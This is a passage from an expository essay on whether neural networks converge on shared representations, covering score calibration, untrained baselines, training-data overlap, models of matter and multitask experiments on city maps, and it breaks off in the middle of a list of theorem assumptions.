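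Calibration can reverse a ranking. A small model with a raw score of 0.45 and a threshold of 0.10 gets a calibrated score of 0.39, while a large model with a raw score of 0.50 and a threshold of 0.40 gets 0.17.

### What survives calibration

Gröger and colleagues repeated the original comparison of language and vision models on 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia, with 204 pairs of models. For each score, they calculated how strongly agreement correlated with the capability of the language model:

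| Score | Correlation before calibration | After |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| CKA with a built-in correction for chance | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Neighbour score, 10 neighbours | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Neighbour score, 100 neighbours | 0.79 | 0.79 |

On both kinds of score, all 204 pairs still agreed more than chance would explain. CKA lost most of its growth with capability, though 0.45 is still a moderate correlation. The neighbour score lost almost nothing, and comparing language models with video models gave the same pattern.

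Gröger and colleagues therefore propose the Aristotelian representation hypothesis, that networks converge on which items are near each other but not necessarily on the overall arrangement. Networks A and B above agree in this sense. The platonic hypothesis implies the Aristotelian one, since items have the same neighbours in identical arrangements, but the reverse doesn't hold.

They also conclude that networks agree on which items are neighbours but not on how close those neighbours are. Their evidence is a version of CKA with a very narrow kernel, which counts only items that are extremely close together. Its raw scores were near 1 but fell to about zero after calibration. This shows how misleading a raw score can be, but it is weak evidence about distances. If the kernel is so narrow that each item resembles only itself, every network has nearly the same table of similarities, which contains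 almost no information about distances. With wider kernels, agreement beyond chance returned.

Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, suspect that width also has a real effect. They model a representation as a sum of a few attributes, each with its own direction. In a wider network, these directions can be closer to perpendicular, so the attributes interfere less and the similarity between two items depends more on which attributes they share. Across 30 representations, the attribute directions did become closer to perpendicular with width, but the representations did not. Calibration removes only what shuffled pairs can also produce, so it should leave most of any such real gain.

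### A dispute about the highest layer

Shi and colleagues argue that the calibration itself may have removed the trend in CKA. When the score is the highest across all pairs of layers, its threshold tends to follow the pair with the highest chance level, but the two networks may agree best at quite different layers. Their best agreement is then compared with a threshold set by other layers. If the effective dimension of those other layers grows quickly with model size, the calibrated score can fall while agreement rises.

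They tested this on four families of language models by measuring the rank correlation between CKA score and model size. Calibrating the highest score changed the correlation from 0.68 to −0.85 in the LLaMA-1 family, from 0.89 to −0.02 in BLOOMZ and from 0.88 to 0.18 in OpenLLaMA. In Pythia, where raw agreement grew faster than the threshold, it fell only from 0.93 to 0.89. When they chose the middle or last layer in advance, the calibrated correlation kept its sign in all four families. Two of the families had only three sizes each, too few for a significant trend.

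Calibration should hardly affect the version of CKA with a built-in correction, because its chance level is already zero at every layer. In the four families, calibration changed its trend by at most 0.06. But in Gröger and colleagues' 204 pairs, its correlation with capability disappeared after calibration. That result doesn't easily fit this account, though the discrepancy may be because the two groups measured the trend differently.

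It is still unclear whether overall arrangements converge. There is better evidence that neighbours converge, though this result also depends on how researchers prepare the representations. At the middle layer of the BLOOMZ models, the neighbour score rose with size when Shi and colleagues clipped extreme values first, as Huh and colleagues had done. When they only scaled each representation to the same length, the trend reversed, from 0.84 to −0.92.

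### What untrained networks score

Shuffling shows how high a score would be if the items had nothing to do with each other, but it can't show how much of the agreement comes from training. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, gave 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and truthfulness to 14 language models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. They compared the trained models with one another, and did the same for untrained versions with random weights. The untrained networks agreed more on both scores:

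| | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.864 | 0.612 |
| Neighbour score, 5 neighbours | 0.592 | 0.435 |

These are raw scores, and CKA on 800 items is unreliable for models this wide. The neighbour result is harder to dismiss because chance would give less than 0.01. That result would pass any shuffling test, so calibrating by shuffling can't replace a comparison with untrained networks.

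Usama and Chang attribute the high starting point to the models' shared design. All are transformers, in which each word can draw only on earlier words and each layer adds its result to that of the layer before. They think training then drives the models apart as each develops its own way of solving problems. The test problems probably also contribute to the high starting point. Even a random network tends to represent similar inputs similarly, and the 800 problems came from four test sets with different formats. Two untrained networks could agree a good deal just by representing arithmetic problems as similar to one another.

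The size of the gap is uncertain and evidently depends a lot on the choice of layers and problems. Elsewhere in the same paper, the trained models average a CKA of 0.83 on easy problems and 0.90 on hard ones, about the same as the untrained networks.

The finding also applies only to comparisons between transformer language models. An untrained language model and an untrained vision model receive completely different inputs, so they might hardly agree. High agreement between two language models is therefore poor evidence that both have learned the structure of the world, but this experiment does not explain away the smaller agreement between language and vision models.

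### Agreement comes in kinds

Shi and colleagues think that much of the dispute over the platonic hypothesis arises because researchers test different kinds of agreement. They call one criterion stronger than another if every pair of networks that meets the first also meets the second. Requiring the same nearest neighbours is a weak criterion, requiring all the distances between items to come in the same order is stronger, and requiring the same distances is stronger still. In its ideal form, the hypothesis is that networks have the same distances, but the main evidence for it comes from comparing nearest neighbours.

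Some criteria don't imply each other in either direction, so the criteria form a lattice, or branching order, rather than a single ranking. A linear readout is a weighted sum of a network's activity that indicates something about the input, such as whether a picture shows an animal. Suppose a network places three items at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 2), so that the second is nearest to the first. If another network triples the first coordinate, the third item becomes the nearest. Every linear readout still works once its weight on that coordinate is divided by three, so the two networks support the same linear readouts even though their nearest neighbours differ.

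Details of training that have nothing to do with the world can affect which kind of agreement two networks reach. Shi and colleagues show this in linear autoencoders, simple networks that compress their input and then reconstruct it. The second half of the network can undo any stretching by the first, so many representations reconstruct the input equally well. Ordinary gradient descent, which adjusts the weights in small steps, does not remove the stretching that came from the random starting weights. Of 48 pairs of runs at each amount of training data, none agreed on distances or on neighbours within the tolerance. Even in the limit of unlimited data, none of 500 pairs did.

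From about 4,000 training examples, the runs agreed on which linear readouts were available, whichever training method was used. With weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, they also agreed reliably on distances. So in this model, a routine training choice can produce agreement on distances that more data alone can't.

Real networks only partly follow the theory. In networks trained on images, all 96 pairs of runs with weight decay agreed on distances and neighbours. Without weight decay, all 96 pairs still agreed on neighbours at 250,000 images, which Shi and colleagues had not predicted. Agreement on neighbours seems more robust in practice than the linear model suggests.

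The training objective can matter in a similar way. In another mathematical model, two objectives that both teach a network which items go together produce different distances between items but rank those distances in the same order. In all 64 pairs of real image networks trained with those two objectives, the networks differed even in which items were neighbours. In 136 pairs of existing vision and language models, allowing for any stretching of distances that preserves their order accounted for almost none of the disagreement left after a simple adjustment of scale and starting point.

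Someone who wants to understand a network may need yet another kind of agreement. Dhimoila, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity*, distinguish translation, which converts one network's representations into another's, from concept consistency, in which individual concepts match one to one. They extracted concepts from three vision models with sparse autoencoders, which rewrite each representation as a combination of a few features. They then trained the autoencoders for translation, for matching concepts or for both:

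| Trained for | Translation score | Concept-matching score |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | 0.73 | 0.22 |
| Matching concepts | 0.14 | 0.60 |
| Both | 0.73 | 0.62 |

Achieving one goal did not reliably achieve the other. In the terms of Wentworth and Lorell's theorem, a good translation function between two learners may exist even when the pieces an interpretability tool finds in one have no counterparts in the other. In a test of the benchmark, people shown images for one concept were better at picking out its partner in another model when the combined score was high.

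### The test items matter too

How much two networks agree depends on which items they are tested on. Bangachev and colleagues ranked English words by how common they are and split them into groups of 500. For each group, they measured agreement between language models and text-embedding models, which turn a piece of text into a single vector. Agreement fell steadily as the words became rarer, even when the researchers compared only nouns or only words that every model handles as a single unit. They attribute this to noise, because a network that has seen few examples of a word can estimate its meaning only roughly. A test set of common items will therefore overstate agreement about rare ones.

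Difficulty also affects how closely models agree, and two models can agree closely about a question that neither understands. Usama and Chang found that models agreed more on problems that most of them got wrong than on problems that most got right, with a CKA of 0.90 against 0.83. They suggest that models spread their attention thinly over the whole text of a hard problem, which makes their representations more alike. In mathematics, however, agreement was lower on hard problems (0.76) than on easy ones (0.89).

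The number of items in the test set changes what the neighbour score measures. An item's ten nearest neighbours are the closest 1% in a set of 1,000, but in a set of 100,000 they must be almost identical to it. Scores from test sets of different sizes cannot be compared directly, and agreement between text and images falls sharply on large sets.

### A procedure for a particular pair

Someone comparing two networks that read X-rays could proceed as follows.

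1. **Choose the kind of agreement that the purpose requires.** Finding similar past cases requires shared neighbours. Reading the same diagnoses from both networks requires shared linear readouts, and explaining one network's features through the other's requires concepts that match one to one. A rule that flags every scan beyond a certain distance from normal requires shared distances.
2. **Calibrate the score.** Fix the layers and the preparation of the representations in advance, then shuffle the pairs. If the comparison searches over layers, repeat the search in every shuffle and also report a fixed layer. When the scans fall into groups, such as chests and hands, shuffle only within each group. Otherwise two networks that can merely tell a chest from a hand will seem to agree about illness.
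3. **Compare with untrained networks.** Use the same designs with random weights on the same scans. Only agreement above that level is evidence that the networks learned something in common.
4. **Vary the test set.** Score rare conditions and difficult scans separately. When the number of scans changes, change the number of neighbours in proportion.

Most of this also works for comparing a network with a doctor. We can't extract a vector from a doctor's mind, but a doctor can pick the ten scans that look most like a given one, which is all the neighbour score requires from them.

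## Checking whether the learners saw the same data

Suppose that two networks that read X-rays agree well above chance and well above their untrained versions. They may agree because the same diseases exist in the world that both learned about. They may also agree because both learned from the same public collection of scans, which the same few hospitals labelled. Or they may share an architecture, an arrangement of layers and connections that favours certain summaries whatever the data. All of these can be partly true at once, but they make different predictions:

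| Source of agreement | Learners with disjoint data | Inputs unlike the training data | Closest resemblance |
|---|---|---|---|
| One world | Agree, and more so as they improve | Capable learners still agree | Between the most capable |
| One body of human-made data | Agree much less | Agreement mostly disappears | Between those with the same dataset |
| One family of architectures | Agree if their designs match | Agreement persists, even if predictions are poor | Between those with the same design |

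Data can be disjoint without being very different. If you split one hospital's archive in half, no scan is in both halves, but each half has the same mix of patients and comes from the same scanners. Archives from a chest clinic and a children's hospital also differ in their patients and scanners.

### When data outweigh priors

There is a general argument that a network's architecture should matter little given enough data. Architecture acts somewhat like a prior, which is what a learner expects before it sees any data, and learners with very different priors should reach nearly the same conclusion once they have seen enough.

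A coin shows how this works. Two learners want to estimate how often it lands heads. One starts with the prior Beta(1,1), which treats every bias as equally likely. The other starts with Beta(20,1), which strongly expects heads. For a prior Beta(a, b), the estimate after some flips is

(a + number of heads) / (a + b + number of flips).

| Flips of the same coin | Beta(1,1) | Beta(20,1) |
|---|---|---|
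| None | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| 7 heads in 10 | 0.67 | 0.87 |
| 700 heads in 1,000 | 0.70 | 0.71 |

After a thousand flips, the priors hardly matter. But if the second learner has a different coin and sees 300 heads, the estimates are 0.70 and 0.31. After a million flips of each coin at the same rates, they are 0.70 and 0.30, so more data from the same coins makes the gap slightly wider. The gap closes only if the learners flip each other's coins. Similarly, another decade on the island wouldn't give Wentworth's islanders the concept of snow, but they would soon form it if they moved somewhere snowy.

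Data also can't outweigh a prior on questions they have no bearing on. A learner could see a million of the objects whose shape and colour always match and still be unable to infer whether a round blue object belongs with the round ones or the blue ones, so its answer would depend on its prior. Architecture should therefore matter most on inputs unlike the training data.

Learners with the same architecture and data can still differ where the data are sparse. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (2025) compares language models that differ only in the random numbers used in training. Their predictions converged for frequent words and function words such as "the", but for other words they could end up further apart than before training.

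### Vision models with different training data

Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, trained pairs of small networks, including image classifiers and language models, and varied the share of training examples that both networks in a pair saw, from none to all. The two networks in each pair had the same architecture, task and amount of data.

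CKA rose steadily with the overlap on both familiar and unfamiliar kinds of test data, with a few exceptions among networks that compress and regenerate pictures. These scores are not corrected for chance, but the chance level should not change much when only the overlap does, so chance probably doesn't explain the trend. Li and colleagues also measured how well the degree of overlap predicts the score, and got 0.360 for overlap in data alone and 0.747 for overlap in both data and tasks.

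Even when the two networks in a pair had no examples in common, their examples came from the same collection. Sharing the same examples still raised agreement. Small networks with limited data probably learn many chance patterns in their own sample, and this effect should shrink as datasets grow.

Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, found little effect of training data in larger systems. For each of 162 vision models, they reduced a table of similarities between 22,248 pictures of objects to 50 dimensions. One dimension might be high for animals, another for things with a certain texture. A dimension's universality is how closely it recurs in the other models on average, where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match in every other model.

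Seven of the models shared an architecture and an objective but were trained on different web-scale collections of captioned pictures. Their universality varied less than that of seven models picked at random. Six models trained on a much larger version of a standard image collection scored no differently from six similar models trained on the smaller version. But in a separate comparison of four networks that differed only in training data, the one trained only on faces scored 0.056, while those trained on varied objects scored 0.102 to 0.106.

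Mahner and colleagues conclude that training data do not explain universality, and suggest that the shared dimensions reflect the visual world itself. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because the seven web collections all contain what people like to photograph and post, so they are biased in nearly the same way. The data for the network trained on faces had a very different bias. The score also measures how much a model has in common with the whole set of models, so two models with equal scores may not agree closely with each other.

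Monkeys provide better evidence that universal dimensions reflect the visual world. Models with more universal dimensions were better at predicting activity in the part of two macaques' brains that recognises objects, with a correlation of 0.74. Macaques don't learn from captioned pictures on the web, but their eyes are much like ours, and people had selected the objects in the test pictures. Universality also rose in eight of nine models that other researchers had trained further to match human judgements of similarity. It is therefore hard to tell whether a model in this collection is universal or just human-like.

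### Language models that never read the same language

Text allows a cleaner separation, because one model can learn only from German and another only from Chinese. In *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026) compared models for nine languages, each with its own vocabulary and training text. They checked the text for leaks and found at most 0.1% English in the other languages' text. They then gave each pair of models the same sentences in translation.

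CKA averaged 0.78 for correctly matched sentences and 0.17 when the researchers shuffled the pairs. It rose as the training text increased from 5 to 1,000 megabytes. Comparing individual words instead of whole sentences gave lower scores, 0.38 for matched pairs and 0.03 for shuffled ones. Shuffling doesn't change either architecture, so a shared design can't by itself explain the gap between matched and shuffled scores. Sentence length and names also survive translation, though, and may contribute to it. Results were similar for five larger models from different research groups.

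The models could also use each other's representations. Zhou and colleagues used translated sentences to find a rotation that converts the English model's activity into the German model's. Then, while the German model was completing a sentence about one country's capital, they inserted the English model's rotated activity for a different country. In most cases the German model switched to the English model's answer. This is stronger evidence than a high score because the German model has to use the inserted activity.

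*Brains and language models converge on a shared conceptual space* (2025) reports a similar result for models each trained only on English, Chinese or French. It also found that the models' representations helped predict brain activity across speakers of the three languages as they listened to the same story.

Models can therefore agree without being trained on the same sentences, but texts with no sentences in common can still describe the same things. French and German writers both write about capitals, football and the weather, and often about the same events. Agreement was also weaker between distant languages, at 0.64 for Chinese and Arabic compared with 0.82 for English and German, and difference in grammar was the best single predictor of how much two models agreed. Speakers of Chinese and Arabic live in the same world, so some of the agreement must come from the form of the data.

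These models mostly shared an architecture, but other evidence suggests that a shared architecture is not enough to produce agreement, although untrained language models can score highly. *MOSAIC* (2026) compares networks that encode microscope images of tissue. Of four networks with the same kind of training objective, only Virchow and Virchow2 had exactly the same architecture. In two separate image collections, sharing an architecture went with lower agreement on scores sensitive to distances. This is only one pair, but it is a clear counterexample to the idea that the same architecture guarantees the same representation.

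### Fifty-nine models of matter

Chemistry is a better test than photographs or sentences, which come from people, because nobody decides how atoms bind. In *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models*, Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared 59 models of molecules, materials and proteins. Some take a molecule as a string of letters, and others take the positions of its atoms in space. The protein models take either the sequence of building blocks or the folded shape. The 59 also include three general language models, DeepSeek R1, Qwen3 and GPT OSS. The set is less varied than the number suggests, because it counts different sizes and versions of one design separately, and each language model three times.

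More than half of the models are interatomic potentials, networks that predict the energy of an arrangement of atoms and usually the forces on them. They learned from several datasets, some of inorganic materials and some of small molecules, so one can compare the influence of data with that of architecture.

The researchers gave the models up to 50,000 structures from each test collection and recorded the last layer before the output. Their main score is a version of CKA that counts only pairs of structures that are close neighbours in both models. They also used distance correlation, which compares all the distances at once, and information imbalance, which measures how well one model's neighbours predict another's:

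Δ(A → B) ≈ (2 / N) × the average rank in B of each item's nearest neighbour in A.

If the item nearest to a given one in A is on average the 100th nearest in B, among 1,000 items, the imbalance is 0.2. A value near 0 means that A contains the information in B, and a value near 1 means that A contains none of it. Unlike the other scores, the imbalance can be different from A to B than from B to A, so it can show that one model contains all the information in the other and more.

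On familiar materials, models that predicted energy more accurately also agreed more with the most accurate model, as the platonic hypothesis predicts. Models that read strings agreed with models that read atomic positions more than language models have agreed with vision models. The test molecules were small and close to their resting shapes, so a string that records which atoms are connected leaves little out, which makes this higher agreement less surprising.

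But the training dataset had more influence than the architecture. An eSEN model and an EqV2 model trained on the same large materials dataset had more similar representations than two eSEN models trained on different datasets. Weak models each had a different representation. MACE-OFF, which was trained on small molecules, differed from nearly all the other potentials, including one of almost the same design trained on materials. It still predicted the energies of small molecules well, so accuracy on one kind of input doesn't require the common representation. The researchers think MACE-OFF's solution works only locally, and a competing model with a representation similar to the others' does much better on a broader test.

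The pattern reversed on inputs unlike the training data. Most of the potentials had been trained on inorganic materials, and the researchers tested them on large, complex molecules. Nearly all predicted poorly, but their representations contained almost the same information, much more so than on familiar materials. The representations also grouped by architecture instead of by dataset. Edamadaka and colleagues describe this as a collapse onto representations that lack the features needed to describe such molecules. The models agreed because they all lacked the same features, much as language models in an earlier comparison agreed most on problems they got wrong.

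The comparison also depends on the choice of score. Agreement about close neighbours was higher on the familiar materials, but agreement about the overall arrangement was higher on the unfamiliar molecules. Someone who looked only at the overall arrangement would conclude that the models understood the molecules better.

Each explanation in the opening table is right about part of these results. Good models converge on familiar materials, but they are most alike when they share a dataset, and on unfamiliar molecules their similarity depends mainly on architecture. The coins suggest that this is because a model relies on its prior wherever it lacks enough data to outweigh it.

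Some of the convergence may also reflect a shared method of calculation rather than nature. The potentials learned their energies from approximate quantum-mechanical calculations, and nearly all the materials models used the same approximation or a closely related one. MACE-OFF, the outlier, learned from a different approximation as well as from different molecules.

A later comparison of seven leading potentials, described in Imperial College London's *Imperial study finds AI models share a common "language" for materials*, also found similar arrangements despite differences in design and data. These arrangements preserved the main trends of the periodic table. Such models therefore seem to share a good deal of real chemistry, at least for the kinds of atomic surroundings in their training data.

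### Do networks converge on reality or on a statistic?

In 2026 several papers accepted the evidence of agreement but questioned what it is agreement about. In Huh and colleagues' mathematical argument, networks converge on a number for each pair of observations, which says how much more often the two occur together than chance would predict:

log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) · P(b)) ].

If "January" and "snow" each appear in 1% of passages, they would appear together by chance in 0.01%. If they actually appear together in 0.05%, the ratio is 5, and its base-2 logarithm is about 2.3.

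*Reality and Practice* argues that this statistic is a property of whatever process generates the data, and that the mathematics doesn't require an ideal object behind it. It draws on the later work of the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, who held that the things we call by one name may be linked only by overlapping resemblances. On this view, categories are useful compressions, pictures and words go together because of how people use them under physical constraints, and networks converge on a snapshot of a human practice that keeps changing.

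Other critics reach similar conclusions for different reasons. Ramidi and Scharp (2026), in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, accept that text, images, sound and brain recordings have a common structure, but point out that all these data come from people on Earth, so the structure may reflect human brains or earthly surroundings. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, argue that agreement can't establish what a representation is about. If a state that usually responds to dogs also responds to a horse in bad light, the correlation alone doesn't show whether it means "dog" or "dog, or horse in bad light". Two networks could agree perfectly and both make this mistake. They think the evidence supports only the weaker claim that models trained on large datasets develop similar useful structures.

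The months of the year show how closely such statistics can follow the world. Language models arrange them in a circle, and Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, explain why. How often two months appear together in text depends almost entirely on how far apart they are in the year. The researchers prove that a simple word model trained on such statistics will place month number i at

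(cos(2πi/12), sin(2πi/12)),

up to scale, along with smaller waves that repeat several times a year. They found the same shape in large language models.

They then removed every sentence that mentions two months together, and the circle survived. It survived because the season also affects the use of many other words, such as those for weather, crops and holidays, and each month's links to those words are enough to place it on the circle. The season is a latent variable, like temperature in the box of gas. The critics are right that the circle comes from co-occurrence, but the text has that pattern because of the seasons, which come from the Earth's orbit around the Sun.

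A statistic can be accurate for one place and not hold in another. Text from Australia should link January with beaches, and text from Norway should link it with skis, but both should put the months in the same circular order.

The models of matter support only part of the relational reading. That reading correctly implies that models with different data can have different endpoints, since the models grouped by training dataset on familiar materials. The evidence fits less well with the idea that human practice holds the categories together. Practice affects which molecules chemists simulate and which approximation they use, but it doesn't determine which arrangement of atoms has the lower energy. The potentials also learn to predict energies and forces, so a statistic about which things occur together doesn't obviously describe their endpoint. On unfamiliar molecules, the models converged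 on something that came mostly from their designs, which neither the platonic nor the relational reading predicts.

Landau and Keren allow that the platonic hypothesis can mean only that networks learn a statistical model of whatever generates their observations. On that reading, much of the disagreement disappears. The rest matters in practice because two networks that have learned from the same statistics may both fail when the world departs from those statistics.

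### Estimating the overlap for a particular system

Developers' own descriptions of their training data are the first place to look. Li and colleagues found from such documents that GPT, Llama, PaLM, Phi and Jamba had all used parts of Common Crawl, a vast copy of the web, and that the first three had also used Wikipedia and books. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026), which reports convergence between large models, concedes that fully independent training data are "unattainable" at this scale, but says that a vision model and a language model share little data directly. They do share few files, but one model can train on the picture from a web page while the other trains on its text.

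If both datasets are open, an auditor can search them for identical and nearly identical items, as Zhou and colleagues did for stray English. The auditor should also compare the sources, since two collections of chest scans from one hospital are not independent even if they share no patients. A network may also have learned from another network's outputs, which is called distillation. It then indirectly learns from some of the other network's data, even if its own dataset contains none of those files. The DeepSeek R1 model in the study of matter was a distilled version built on Llama.

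When the training data are closed, an auditor can test for shared data indirectly by comparing agreement on old public items with agreement on items that nobody has published, such as scans made last week. If agreement drops sharply on the new items, shared exposure probably explains much of the agreement on the old ones, provided that the new items are no harder. If the developer gives access to the network's internal activity, the auditor can also check which well-documented networks it most resembles, since the models of matter grouped by dataset on familiar inputs. Such a resemblance is only a hint of shared data, because a shared training objective can produce it too.

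Checking whether a doctor and a network saw the same files would miss the main overlap in their training, which is medical teaching. The network may have learned from thousands of reports by doctors who went to medical schools similar to the doctor's. If so, its agreement with the doctor about pneumonia comes partly from those reports. A network that learned from unlabelled scans would provide more independent evidence, though people still decided whom to scan and why.

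When training data are undisclosed, nobody can tell which inputs are unfamiliar to a model, so nobody can properly run the test on unfamiliar inputs that was most revealing in chemistry. Edamadaka and colleagues could name the datasets behind each scientific model, but for the language models they could list only "Internet". The language models agreed well with chemistry models on molecules written as strings, which may be because they had learned some chemistry or because they had seen the same strings in public databases. When the researchers gave Qwen3 the positions of the atoms instead, its representations were close to noise. This suggests that familiarity was important, although long lists of coordinates are also hard for a language model to process.

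Some made-up numbers show how much evidence this uncertainty costs. Suppose that two networks with disjoint data would agree with probability 0.9 if the world fixes their abstractions, and 0.3 if shared data do. Agreement then favours the world by 3 to 1. If the networks have the same data, they would agree with probability 0.95 or 0.9, so agreement favours the world by hardly more than 1 to 1. Now suppose that the developers disclose nothing and you think there is an 80% chance that the data are the same. The probabilities of agreement become

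0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.94 and 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78,

and agreement favours the world by only 1.2 to 1, even if the data were in fact disjoint.

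## Checking whether the learners were trained for the same things

Two networks can be trained on the same X-rays for different tasks. One might learn to name the illness and the other to predict how many days the patient will spend in hospital. If learners form only the abstractions that are useful for their tasks, these two could form different ones even from the same data.

### A game with two goals

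The post *Abstractions are not Natural* makes this argument with a small game played on a six-by-six board of black and white squares. A player sees the whole board, moves a cursor one square at a time and can flip the colour of the square under it. Player A scores a point for each black square in the top half and each white square in the bottom half. Player B scores for white squares around the rim and black squares in the middle. The players are otherwise identical, and training penalises both for long programs, so neither can simply store an instruction for each of the 36 squares. Player A would then probably sort the squares into top and bottom, and player B into rim and middle, and neither would have any use for the other's categories.

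This is a thought experiment, but it raises a problem for the natural abstraction hypothesis. If learners must share their goals as well as their senses, surroundings and memory limits to form the same abstractions, the hypothesis amounts to little more than the claim that identical systems form identical abstractions.

A defender of the hypothesis replied in the comments that learners don't need similar goals to converge. A learner without the natural abstractions needs enormous amounts of computing or data to reason, and one whose abstractions don't fit the world will make wrong predictions. Only natural abstractions let a learner reason correctly without such large resources, so capable learners should use them for almost any goal. The defender added that training has to reward fairly general abilities and the learner has to acquire them. A narrow or weak learner may use only a few of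 the natural abstractions. If capable, general learners with different goals failed to converge, the defender would count that as one of the clearest refutations of the hypothesis.

The game favours the sceptic because its world has little structure. The board starts in a random state, so one square gives no information about another, and there is no correlation for a natural latent to explain. A player's target could be any of 2³⁶ patterns (about 69 billion), and almost none of them can be produced by a program much shorter than a list of the 36 colours.

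Now suppose that each square is wired to its mirror image on the other side of the board, so that the two start the same colour and always flip together. Every player can then plan with 18 pairs instead of 36 squares, whatever its target. The colours of the pairs are a natural latent, because they can be read from either side of the board and they explain the whole connection between the sides. Players A and B would share the concept of a pair but still differ over halves and rims. No player could reach a target that put a black square opposite a white one. The post suggests looking for a general theorem showing that a learner can succeed only at goals expressible in natural abstractions.

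Other learners are part of the world too. Another commenter put both players on one board, where A has to predict B's moves and so needs the concepts of rim and middle. People have likewise worked out the dance honeybees use to tell each other where to find nectar, although it took years of study by people who wanted to understand bees. An AI system that has to predict people therefore has a reason to model human concepts even if its own goals are very different. It may still not use those concepts in its own decisions.

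### Why more tasks should leave fewer solutions

Huh and colleagues' multitask scaling hypothesis is a machine learning version of the defender's reply. Each task rules out some representations, so fewer representations are good enough for many tasks than for a few. As developers train systems on more tasks, the systems' representations should therefore become more similar.

They found that the better vision models performed across a varied set of visual tasks, the more they resembled each other. They also tested CLIP, a vision model that learned to match pictures with captions and so agrees unusually well with language models. After further training only to sort photographs into fixed categories, CLIP agreed less with language models. Larger models or more data could also explain the first result, but the second compares a model with a more specialised version of itself.

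The hypothesis makes an exception for special-purpose systems, which may do their one job best with shortcuts that no other system needs. Huh and colleagues give protein-folding and lane-keeping programs as examples.

A map shows how tasks rule out solutions. Suppose a learner has to work out where some cities are, but hears only the answers to one kind of question. Some distortions of its map would leave every answer the same:

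| Questions about | Changes to the map that leave the answers the same |
|---|---|
| Distances | Moving, turning or flipping the whole map |
| Angles | The same, and also enlarging it |
| Areas of triangles | Moving, turning or flipping it, and also doubling its width while halving its height |
| Angles and areas | Only moving, turning or flipping it |

A map's angles and areas together determine its shape and scale, though neither is enough alone. Two learners could therefore form the same map from entirely different questions, for example if one was asked about angles and areas and the other about distances.

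### Five thousand cities and seven tasks

Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, ran almost this experiment. The world consists of the coordinates of 5,075 real cities with more than 100,000 people, laid out on a flat map. Each city is named with a random number, which gives no hint of its location. Small transformers learned to complete lines such as "dist(c_0865,c_4879)=769" and were never given the coordinates.

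Five of the seven tasks were to find the distance between two cities, the angle that three cities form, the area of a triangle, a compass direction and the perimeter of a shape. The other two were to determine whether a city lies inside a shape and whether two line segments cross.

Networks that learned one task each arranged the cities very differently. The cities formed thin threads after training on distances, a two-dimensional sheet after angles, separate clumps after compass directions and a diffuse cloud after the inside task. CKA between networks with different tasks fell as low as 0.48, but Park could recover the coordinates with a linear readout from every network except the one for crossing segments, which failed to learn its task. The networks that learned their tasks had therefore all found the same latent variable, location, but had stored it in different arrangements and with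 different extra material.

Training on two tasks at once made the networks much more alike, with CKA above 0.84 for every combination of tasks. The most informative comparisons are between networks with no task in common, such as one trained on angles and areas and another on compass directions and perimeters. Average CKA between these networks reached about 0.85 in the later layers when each was trained on two tasks, and training each on three did not raise it further. A network trained on all seven tasks arranged the cities in a recognisable map of the world.

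Chance doesn't explain these scores, because two unrelated networks with 256-number representations would score at most about 0.06 across about 4,500 cities. Shared city names and a shared text format can't account for the agreement either, since the network that failed at the crossing task had both and still scored near zero against the others. The extra agreement came with the variety of tasks, not more practice. Every network trained on 42 million lines in total, and the single-task networks that succeeded were also accurate at their own tasks.

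No network learned the crossing task when trained on it alone, but a network trained on crossing and any one other task learned both. Park suggests that the network learns a representation of location from the easier task and can then use it for crossing.

This is good evidence that different tasks can lead to the same abstraction, but the case was favourable because every task was a question about location. A network that had to predict the cities' populations might not need a map. Park also used only one architecture and one modality, so the experiment can't show whether very different designs would converge in the same way.

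The number of allowed solutions also doesn't fully explain the result. Networks trained on distances had representations with the least in common with those of the other networks, yet they should have had the least freedom, because distances alone determine the map as completely as angles and areas together. A task can determine the map without determining how the network stores it, as in Shi and colleagues' linear autoencoders. Park leaves open why training on several tasks leads to a more regular arrangement.

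### One hundred cities that some tasks could not place

Agreement about familiar things might not extend to things a network learns later. To test this, Park added 100 imaginary cities in the middle of the Atlantic and called them Atlantis. Park then trained the seven-task network further on Atlantis questions from just one task, mixed with some of its original training data. If the network had a single shared map, learning where Atlantis is from one kind of question should have let it answer the other six kinds.

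Training on angles improved the answers on all the other tasks, while training on distances improved only the answers about distances. Park then tried all 21 pairs of tasks, expecting each pair to do about as well as the better of its two members. Pairs that included distances did worse than expected, so adding correct information about distances made the network less able to use what it learned from the other task.

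A linear readout of location, fitted to the network's representations of ordinary cities, also worked fairly well for Atlantis when the training had left out distances. When the training included them, the errors were nearly ten times as large. A network trained with Atlantis from the start placed it as accurately as any other city, so the location itself wasn't the problem. A network with about four times as many parameters had the same trouble. Park suggests that the later training stored the new cities in a part of the representation that the other tasks don't use. This remains a hypothesis, since the experiments show only a correlation.

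High agreement on old items therefore gives limited assurance about new ones. Updating a system with narrow training may give it new concepts that work for the training task but are unconnected to the concepts it shares with people.

### What an objective treats as the same

Some training objectives reward a network for giving two inputs similar representations, rather than for producing right answers. The two inputs, called a positive pair, are treated as the same thing. They might be two crops of one photograph, or two captions that different people wrote for it. A second part of the objective spreads the representations out, so that the network can't succeed by giving every input the same one. In *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, Balestriero and LeCun (2026) prove a version of the platonic hypothesis for networks of this type, which they call joint-embedding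 predictive architectures (JEPAs).

Their Platonic Representation Theorem has four assumptions:

- All the networks learn about one world, a finite list of states z that each have a fixed probability.
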